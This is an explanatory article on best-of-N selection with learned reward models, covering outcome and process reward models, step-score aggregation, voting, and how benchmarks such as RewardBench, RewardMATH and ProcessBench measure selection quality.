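# Best-of-N selection with learned reward models: measuring selection quality and its failure on unseen tasks

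## How best-of-N selection works

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. An engineer asks the model the same question N times, scores each answer with a second model trained to tell good answers from bad ones, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. Some papers write K instead of N, as *V-STaR* (2024) does with "Best-of-k". *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists the method among the most widely used ways to improve a model's output when the model is used.

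Almost all of the method's difficulties come from the reward model. Its scores are estimates, and selection picks the answer with the highest score, even if the estimate is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the model should score each step of an answer or the answer as a whole, whether choosing by score works better than a simple vote among the answers, and how accurate the scores remain on subjects and language models outside the training data.

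A language model samples one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Best-of-N selection draws several answers to make use of this variation. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs differ. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so all N answers are the same and there is no better one to select.

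Suppose the model answers a given question correctly with probability $p$ on a single run. The chance that at least one of N independent runs is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that ten answers include a correct one 97% of the time when $p=0.3$, and fifty answers do so 99.5% of the time when $p=0.1$. Here $p$ is the success rate on a single question, and using a model's average accuracy on a test instead overestimates the result. For example, if a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 0.5. The formula then gives 99.9% at N = 10, but the true figure is 50% for any N.

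Sampling a correct answer helps only if the selection method then picks it. One simple method is to prefer the answers that the language model gave the highest probability. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a version of this with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Weighting each answer by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer without weighting gave 74.4%. The probabilities were too similar to separate right solutions from wrong ones, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason earlier groups had trained separate models to rank solutions.

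### The algorithm

The *generator* is the language model that produces the answers. A *candidate* is one sampled answer together with its reasoning. The *reward model* takes the question and a candidate and puts out a number meant to track the candidate's quality or correctness. Write $x$ for the question, $\pi$ for the generator, $y$ for a candidate and $\hat r(x,y)$ for the score. Huang and colleagues set the procedure out in three lines:

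1. Draw N candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$ independently from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$.
2. Compute the scores $\hat r(x,y_1),\dots,\hat r(x,y_N)$.
3. Return the candidate $y_{i^\star}$ with the highest score, where

$$i^\star \in \arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,N\}} \hat r(x,y_i)$$

"Arg max" means the index with the largest score. "Independently" means no candidate depends on any other, so all N can run in parallel.

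Huang and colleagues distinguish the learned reward $\hat r$ from the true reward $r^\star$, which might be the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a chat reply, and which nobody can observe when choosing a response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) says that the algorithm "simply pretends" the two are equal.

How strongly does selection reshape what comes out? *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the probability that a particular answer $y$ wins:

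$$\tilde p(y) = \big(P_{<y}+p(y)\big)^N-\big(P_{<y}\big)^N$$

$p(y)$ is the chance that the generator produces $y$ in one draw, and $P_{<y}$ is the chance that it produces something with a lower score, assuming that no two different answers tie. The left-hand term is the chance that no draw scores above $y$. Subtracting the chance that every draw scores below $y$ leaves the chance that $y$ is drawn and no other answer scores higher. At N = 10, a top-scoring answer that appears one time in ten is selected 65% of the time, while a bottom-scoring answer that appears half the time is selected about once in a thousand. These probabilities are the same whether the rare top-scoring answer is excellent or a mistake that the reward model overrates.

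Each extra candidate takes as many resources to generate as the one before but adds less to the expected top score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between expected reward and the resources used for generation, with diminishing returns. For example, if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected top score among $N$ candidates would be $N/(N+1)$. Going from one candidate to four would raise it from 0.50 to 0.80, and going from four to sixteen would add only 0.14.

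### What reward models learn from

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from final answers. *V-STaR* describes the usual recipe for its training set: sample k solutions from the generator for each training problem, check each one, and attach a label $c$ of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The model then learns to output a number $f(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a correct answer. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is binary cross-entropy:

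$$-\big[c\log f(x,y)+(1-c)\log(1-f(x,y))\big]$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a correct candidate and 2.30 on an incorrect one, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. The outcome reward model (ORM) reads the whole chain of reasoning, but its training label depends only on the final answer. This makes labels easy to produce, since a program can compare final answers, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps is still labeled 1, as *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) noted.

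A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that states something incorrect or puts the right solution out of reach unless it is undone. This labeling is slow, and the cleaned training data held 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Other groups have since replaced the annotators with a second language model or with rollouts, which involve continuing a solution many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the correct answer.

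What to do with the steps after a mistake is a choice. Uesato and colleagues labelled all of them incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave no labels past the first mistake, and much later work does the same. In the notation of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, the loss for one solution is then

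$$\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(f(x,y_{1:t}),\,z_t\big)$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step $t$, $z_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 if not, $\ell_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same cross-entropy as before, and $T'$ is the first incorrect step, or the last step if there is none.

Plenty of tasks have no answer key. For a summary or an essay, the usual training data are human choices between two responses to the same prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the loss

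$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the human preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Equal scores predict a coin flip, a lead of one point predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%.

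This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The choice of zero point doesn't affect best-of-N, which needs only the order of the candidates, but it does affect methods that add scores together.

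### Scores and written checks

The reward models above are *discriminative*: they read a candidate and output a number directly. A *generative* reward model writes out a check of the candidate and then gives a verdict. For an ORM the written check ends in a question such as whether the answer is correct, followed by "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

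Since a different check might reach a different verdict, the score is an average over M sampled checks.

No ready-made set of example checks exists to train on, so Lee and colleagues follow earlier work in having an ordinary language model write them. They discard every check whose verdict disagrees with the known label and use the rest for standard next-token training. The generative PRM works similarly but gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it marks as wrong, and ends with "Yes" only if every step passed. Its score comes from that last verdict, so there is no need to combine step scores.

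Written checks take a lot of computation. With 16 candidates and 10 checks for each, one question requires 160 written checks on top of the answers. Lee and colleagues judge the extra computation worthwhile for the outcome version, which was the most robust of the four types across 14 subjects.

### From step scores to one score

A discriminative PRM hands back a list of numbers, $s_1,\dots,s_k$ for a solution of $k$ steps, and best-of-N needs a single number. An *aggregation rule* turns one into the other. Four are common:

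| Rule | Score of the candidate |
|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ |
| Product | $s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_k$ |
| Average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Last step | $s_k$ |

Taking the minimum step score rates a solution by its weakest step. Averaging the step scores lets strong steps make up for a weak one, which is odd for a proof, since one false step can invalidate it.

Whether it makes sense to multiply the step scores or use only the last one depends on the training labels. A PRM trained without any steps after the first mistake has in effect learned the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. A PRM trained with the method of Uesato and colleagues has learned to predict at each step whether everything so far is correct, so its last score already estimates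 whether the whole solution is correct. Multiplying its scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

The product also penalizes long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, while the minimum stays at 0.95. In practice, the choice of rule has made little difference. Lightman and colleagues, choosing among 1,860 candidates per problem, solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences among all four rules.

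### Voting and the oracle

When answers are short and comparable, such as a number or a letter, the candidates can vote. Let $a_i$ be the final answer of candidate $i$. *Majority voting*, which Wang and colleagues introduced under the name self-consistency, uses no reward model and returns the most frequent answer:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[a_i=a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Weighted voting* replaces each vote with the candidate's reward score $s(y_i)$:

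$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[a_i=a]\;s(y_i)$$

Uesato and colleagues used this rule and credited it to the "voting verifier" of *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022). They returned the highest-scored candidate with the winning answer, so the user gets a worked solution along with the numerical answer.

Weighted voting is equivalent to majority voting when every candidate has the same positive score, and to best-of-N when every candidate has a different answer. Both voting methods need a program that can extract final answers and tell when two of them match, so unlike best-of-N, they can't be applied directly to essays or summaries. Weighted voting can also go wrong with preference scores, because these can be negative, and a candidate with a negative score lowers the total for its own answer.

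Two reference points need no selector. *Single-sample accuracy* is the share of questions that one randomly chosen candidate gets right. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate among the N. For $Q$ questions, with $a_q^\star$ the correct answer to question $q$, it is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\max_{i}\;\mathbb 1[a_{q,i}=a_q^\star]$$

No method that picks from the candidates can do better than that.

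### Four candidates, worked through

Suppose a generator gives four candidates for one maths question, each with three steps, and a PRM scores the steps.

| Candidate | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.99, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.582 | 0.857 | 0.98 |
| B | 15 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| C | 12 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
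| D | 18 | 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.243 | 0.700 | 0.90 |

Best-of-N with the minimum rule returns B and the answer 15. With the product, the average or the last step, it returns A and the answer 12. Candidate A has one doubtful step between two near-certain ones, and only the minimum rule scores A by that step alone. Candidate D's first step looks wrong, so the minimum rule ranks D last, but the last-step rule, which ignores the earlier steps, ranks it second.

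Majority voting returns 12, which has two votes, while 15 and 18 have one each. Weighted voting with the minimum scores also returns 12, because candidates A and C together give it 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, compared with 0.80 for 15 and 0.30 for 18. The same minimum scores therefore lead to 15 if each candidate is considered separately, but to 12 if the scores of candidates with the same answer are added.

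That pooled result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every minimum score leaves the candidates in the same order, so best-of-N still returns B. But the total for 12 becomes 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, while 15 has 0.64, so weighted voting switches to 15. Weighted voting therefore needs a reward model whose score sizes are meaningful, whereas best-of-N only needs one that puts the candidates in the right order.

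None of this shows which answer is correct. If it is 12, half the candidates are right and only the minimum rule selects a wrong answer. If it is 15, only the minimum rule selects the right one. If it is 18, every method here fails, even though the question counts as solvable under the oracle. If it is 20, only more candidates or a better generator could have helped.

### Where the method came from

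Researchers were choosing from lists of candidate outputs before large language models existed. In work that Collins first published in 2000, a parser proposed several grammatical trees for a sentence and a second model reordered them using about 500,000 extra features. Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, report that this raised the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 88.2% to 89.75%. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, reranked the 50 most probable trees for each sentence and raised the score from 89.7 to 91.0. Always choosing the best tree would have scored 96.8, so the reranker gained 1.3 of a possible 7.1 points. In translation, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, used 1,000 candidates per Chinese sentence, on data where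 an earlier team's reranking had raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.6% to 32.9%. These lists held a system's most probable outputs rather than independent samples, and the rerankers relied on hand-designed features. Best-of-N took its present form when researchers began building reward models from language models. Stiennon and colleagues used it on summaries in 2020. In 2021 researchers used it on grade-school maths, with 100 candidates per problem, and on question answering with a web browser, for which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, drew up to 64 answers per question.

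### Selection and training

A reward model can also help train the generator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the generator produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N leaves those parameters unchanged and uses the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective" (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

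Reinforcement learning needs extra compute during training, whereas best-of-N selection needs it each time the model answers a question. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, after which each summary took a single run. Selection avoids that training but runs the generator N times for every question. Nakano and colleagues compared the two methods using the same reward model and the same 175-billion-parameter generator. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the original generator 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement-trained version's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Selection's advantage may be partly specific to web browsing, because 64 attempts can visit many more pages than one.

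Best-of-N selection can also supply training data for the generator. In some of their experiments, Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem, kept the one with the highest outcome reward model (ORM) score, and fine-tuned the generator on the selected solutions. The selection step is ordinary best-of-N, but the fine-tuning changes the generator.

When the generator stays fixed, two reward models can score the same candidates, so any difference in the accuracy of their selections comes from the reward models alone.

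## How selection quality is measured

The direct way to compare two selectors is to have both pick from the same candidates, check the picks against an answer key, and plot the share of correct picks against N. The plot should also show single-sample accuracy, majority-voting accuracy and oracle accuracy as reference lines. A selector that scores candidates at random matches single-sample accuracy at every N.

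*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy at different values of N for questions that require applying written rules to a case, such as a contract clause or a benefits policy. Sixteen candidates were drawn per question. With an outcome reward model (ORM) given the full response, accuracy rose from 72.6% at N = 1 to 78.4% at N = 4, 80.4% at N = 8 and 82.0% at N = 16. The first three extra candidates added 5.8 percentage points, and the next twelve added 3.6.

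A second ORM, which saw only the final decision, reached 80.8% at N = 16. The gap of 1.2 points is small partly because every selector gets the same result on a question where all 16 candidates are right or all are wrong. On questions with both right and wrong candidates, the two models scored 77.6% and 71.1%. Reporting those questions separately makes it easier to see which reward model is better.

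### Headroom recovered

Write $A_1$ for single-sample accuracy, $A_N$ for accuracy after selection and $O_N$ for oracle accuracy. *Headroom recovered* is the selector's gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$H_N=\frac{A_N-A_1}{O_N-A_1}$$

Random selection gives 0, the oracle gives 1, and a selector that does worse than random gives a negative number.

For example, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small maths model from Alibaba, on seven maths and science benchmarks. For the same model and benchmarks, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an average single-answer accuracy of 62.9% in *AceMath*. That figure may not come from the same eight answers, so the percentages in the last column are approximate.

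| Selector, N = 8 | Accuracy | Gain over one answer | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6% | −1.3 | −11% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% | 1.3 | 11% |
| Majority voting | 66.2% | 3.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 4.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 6.4 | 54% |
| Oracle | 74.7% | 11.8 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compared their two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models with nine other PRMs. Seven of the nine beat the single answer, but none beat majority voting. Reporting only the gain over a random candidate would make those seven look successful, even though majority voting, which uses no reward model, did better.

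The raw gain also depends on how much improvement is possible from the generator's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B added 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points on GSM8K, and 9.2 of a possible 18.6 on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its raw gain was larger on MMLU STEM, but it recovered only about half of the possible gain there, compared with about 83% on GSM8K.

When the headroom is only 2.9 points, a half-point change in the selector's accuracy moves headroom recovered by 17 percentage points. Lucky guesses also inflate oracle accuracy. A generator that guessed blindly among four options would pick the right letter at least once in eight draws 90% of the time. And because oracle accuracy rises with N, headroom recovered can fall while the selector's accuracy is still improving. The ratio is best reported with the three accuracies used to calculate it.

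### The whole curve from one pool

Nakano and colleagues describe a way to estimate accuracy at many values of N. Their method draws one pool of M candidates for each question and scores them all. For any N up to M, it then averages the selection result over every possible subset of N candidates. This takes fewer candidates than repeated sampling, which at N = 16 draws 16 new candidates for every selection and reuses none of them for other values of N.

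Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from lowest score to highest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the i-th lowest candidate is correct and 0 if not. Candidate i wins exactly when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such subsets out of $\binom{M}{n}$, so the expected accuracy is

$$\hat A_n=\sum_{i=n}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\;c_i$$

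Averaging this over questions gives one point on the curve, and the other points come from the same pool. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated pools equals the true value.

The four candidates in an example pool, ranked from highest to lowest score, are wrong, right, right and wrong. The table shows each candidate's weight.

| Candidate | Correct? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
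|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (i = 4) | No | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Second (i = 3) | Yes | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Third (i = 2) | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score (i = 1) | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected accuracy** | | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0** |

Over the same four values of n, oracle accuracy is 0.5, 0.83, 1 and 1. The reward model scores both right answers above one of the wrong ones, but it scores another wrong answer highest of all. As n grows, the candidates are more likely to include that answer, and the reward model selects it whenever they do.

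*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives each tied candidate the average correctness of its group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. It also notes that with a perfect scorer, the formula becomes the standard estimator of oracle accuracy, usually called pass@N.

The top candidate's weight is n/M, where M is the pool size. With a pool of 64, one candidate per question has half the weight at n = 32 and all of it at n = 64, so the curve is noisiest at large n, and confidence intervals should widen there. A pool several times larger than the largest n of interest avoids this problem.

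Without an answer key, $c_i$ has to come from a source other than the score used for selection, because that score tends to overrate the winner. If four candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation above the true value. Nakano and colleagues therefore judged the winners with a second reward model trained on separate data, and its scores predicted human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected even this second model to overrate the winners at large enough n.

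Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show when a fixed set of noisy judge scores is enough to estimate a selector's quality without bias. With K independent scores per candidate, an unbiased estimate exists only if the selector uses fewer than K of them. If it uses all K, one new score of the selected candidate is sufficient.

### Pairwise accuracy

Measuring a full curve requires many answers from each generator and a way to check them. Most published comparisons of reward models use an indirect measure that takes less work, called *pairwise accuracy*. It is the fraction of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer known to be better, where both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

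For two candidates the link to best-of-N is exact. Let p be the chance that one candidate is correct, and let a be the pairwise accuracy on this question between a right and a wrong candidate from this generator, with a tie counting as half. Both candidates are right with probability $p^2$, and then any choice succeeds. Exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the selector succeeds with probability a. If both are wrong, it fails. So

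$$A_2=p^2+2p(1-p)\,a$$

Setting a to 0.5 gives p, and setting it to 1 gives the oracle's $1-(1-p)^2$. The gain over p is $p(1-p)(2a-1)$, and the oracle's gain is $p(1-p)$. Headroom recovered at N = 2 is the ratio of these gains, $2a-1$, so a reward model that ranks three out of four pairs correctly recovers half of the available gain.

Over a whole test set, headroom recovered is the average of $2a-1$ across questions, with each question weighted by its own $p(1-p)$. The weight is largest for questions that the generator gets right about half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. A benchmark with a different mix of pairs can give a different number even if every judgement is the same.

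The measure a compares answers to the same question because comparisons across questions can be misleading. A reward model could give high scores to all answers on easy questions and low scores to all answers on hard ones. Right answers would then score higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores would not help choose among answers to any one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a related example with ties. The best of four responses has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four its top mark, so the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

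Beyond two candidates, a no longer settles the result. Consider two invented reward models for a question with p = 0.5:

- Model A scores one wrong answer in ten above every right answer, and the other wrong answers below every right answer.
- Model B scores one right answer in ten below every wrong answer, and the other right answers above every wrong answer.

Both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.9. Their accuracies after selection are $0.95^N-0.45^N$ for A and $1-0.55^N+0.05^N$ for B.

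| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 77% | 91% |
| 8 | 66% | 99% |
| 64 | 4% | 100% |

A sample of 64 candidates almost always contains one of the wrong answers that A overrates. B's mistakes are at the bottom of the ranking, so they don't affect which candidate is selected. Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking, but selection at large N depends only on the top, which corresponds to one end of the ROC curve rather than the area beneath it.

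### The preference benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the most widely used test of reward models. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Newer benchmarks tend to have one good answer and several bad ones per prompt, which is closer to the choice a best-of-N selector makes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chat users. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. The six subjects are factuality, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties subject covers questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a reward model should score every correct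 answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the correct answers' scores.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on over 18,000 pairs and on a separate set of lists in which the winner must outscore every loser. The list format is harder. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 81.5% on helpfulness pairs and 63.9% on helpfulness lists. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with them on only 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs, so small differences near the top of the table may not be meaningful.

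Accuracy on lists can't be calculated from accuracy on pairs, because the three comparisons in a list all involve the same winner and so aren't independent. Random scores put the winner above all three losers 25% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model with pair accuracy $a$ would do this with probability $a^3$, or 12.5% for random scores.

Most of the fine-tuned text-generating judges in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) were trained to choose between two answers, and could hardly follow the required format when given more than two or told to score one at a time. General language models can follow the format, but they often give several answers the same score when grading them separately.

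### How well the benchmarks predict selection

The clearest failure is in RewardBench's maths split, which pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by GPT-4. People skip steps and write tersely, so a reward model can distinguish the two by style without checking any maths. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a replacement called RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4 in machine style, with nine incorrect solutions from various models. The reward model must score the correct solution above all nine.

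Liu and colleagues put the two sets of results side by side:

| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1% | 34.0% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
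| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a solution faces nine opponents instead of one, but nearly all of the drop must come from the change in the solutions themselves. ArmoRM lost 1.3% of its RewardBench comparisons. If it lost each of nine comparisons at that rate, it would fail on at most 11.7% of problems, however the failures overlapped. It actually failed on 79.5%. The two models near 69% are large and trained for maths, so size and specialisation seem to help. On the nine-opponent test, the Skywork PRM beat four models that scored about 95% or more on RewardBench, although its own RewardBench score was the lowest in the table.

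Kim and colleagues also optimised generators against the reward models. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of this optimisation, while RewardBench scores barely correlated with them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that some recent progress on standard reward benchmarks may be overfitting. They test for it by rewording inputs in ways that should not change the ranking.

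Some studies have found that reward models with higher benchmark scores also do better at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 candidates per prompt, all from one 8-billion-parameter generator, on seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average accuracy after selection. Scores on the benchmark's maths section predicted accuracy on maths and code especially well. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher benchmark scores brought larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

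Zhou and colleagues selected the best of five responses and found that RMB's rankings correlated positively with the selection results. Its lists generally correlated more strongly than its pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. Yet Malik and colleagues report good correlations with best-of-N for their own benchmark and others. The range of reward models tested probably explains some of this disagreement. Malik and colleagues' 113 models included many weak ones, which almost any reasonable test will rank below strong ones. Someone choosing a reward model usually needs to rank a few popular models of similar quality, which is much harder.

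In work on images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a scorer's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved selection across eight combinations of captioning and question-answering tasks. In one comparison, a 2-billion-parameter scorer beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 3.6 points, even though the larger one did better on the benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the result depends on the pool of candidates. This fits the two-candidate formula, because *a* depends on both the reward model and the generator, and a benchmark measures it on other models' answers.

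These benchmarks are a reasonable way to rule out weak reward models. Choosing among the rest requires testing them directly on candidates from the generator they will be used with.

RewardBench no longer separates good models well, and models score about 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. In the published RewardBench 2 table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Those two chat models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the table is weak evidence of how well today's strongest models judge. Precise instructions remained the hardest subject, with a best score of 66.3%. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer test, reports both pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy for 24 model configurations and checks whether rankings hold when the prompt is paraphrased.

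### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a PRM can find the wrong step in a solution, which is what it is trained to do and which none of these other measures shows. Given a maths problem and a step-by-step solution, a model must output the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

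The benchmark has 3,400 solutions from twelve generators, on problems from GSM8K up to olympiad level. At least three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five, until three gave the same answer. The researchers dropped the solutions that never reached this agreement, about 30% of the total. Requiring this agreement makes the labels reliable, but it probably also removes many of the subtlest errors.

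The score is called F1, but it differs from the usual F1 of precision and recall. Let e be the share of flawed solutions on which the model finds the exact first error, and c the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F1=\frac{2ec}{e+c}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of c, the share of correct solutions a model passes, and e, the share of errors it finds. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that passes everything (c = 1, e = 0) scores 0. One PRM in Zhang and colleagues' comparison passed 95% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems but found 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7%.

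Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 78.3%, the highest of the reward models they tested. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that they only prompted to criticise each step, scored 87.9%. Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare PRMs. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall of the models it compared, more than a year and a half after that model's release.

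### Right answers from wrong steps

Best-of-N accuracy counts a solution as a success if its final answer is correct, even when one of its steps is wrong. Among solutions with correct final answers, ProcessBench found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

Zhang and colleagues, also from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue against judging PRMs by best-of-N accuracy alone, because some solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps. A strict PRM gives such a solution a low score and may pick a wrong answer instead, which lowers its accuracy even though it judged the steps correctly. A lenient PRM gives the solution a high score, so its accuracy overstates how well it judges steps. Developers who tune for best-of-N accuracy will then drift towards models that judge the final answer and ignore the steps.

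Their main evidence comes from training the same base model on three kinds of step label. The rollout labels and the language-model labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels were Lightman and colleagues' published set of about 264,000 samples.

| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5% |
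| Human annotators | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two measures. But their best-of-8 scores span only one percentage point and are all below the 66.2% of majority voting, so their order on that measure could easily be noise. A fourth model, trained on an older set of rollout labels, came last on both measures (64.3% and 28.9%), and Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs did better than all four on both. The table is good evidence that best-of-8 accuracy can differ very little between models that differ greatly in error-finding, but weak evidence of a trade-off between the two abilities.

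Two further results support the idea that PRMs drift towards scoring the final answer. On the ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step, every other open PRM they tested found the error less than half the time on average, while their own two found it 54% and 58% of the time. (The GSM8K part of that average rests on only seven cases.) For four of the PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Under the minimum rule, that score becomes the score for the whole response, so these PRMs often act as ORMs.

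*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both discriminative and generative PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes part of this leniency to training data in which correct steps far outnumber incorrect ones.

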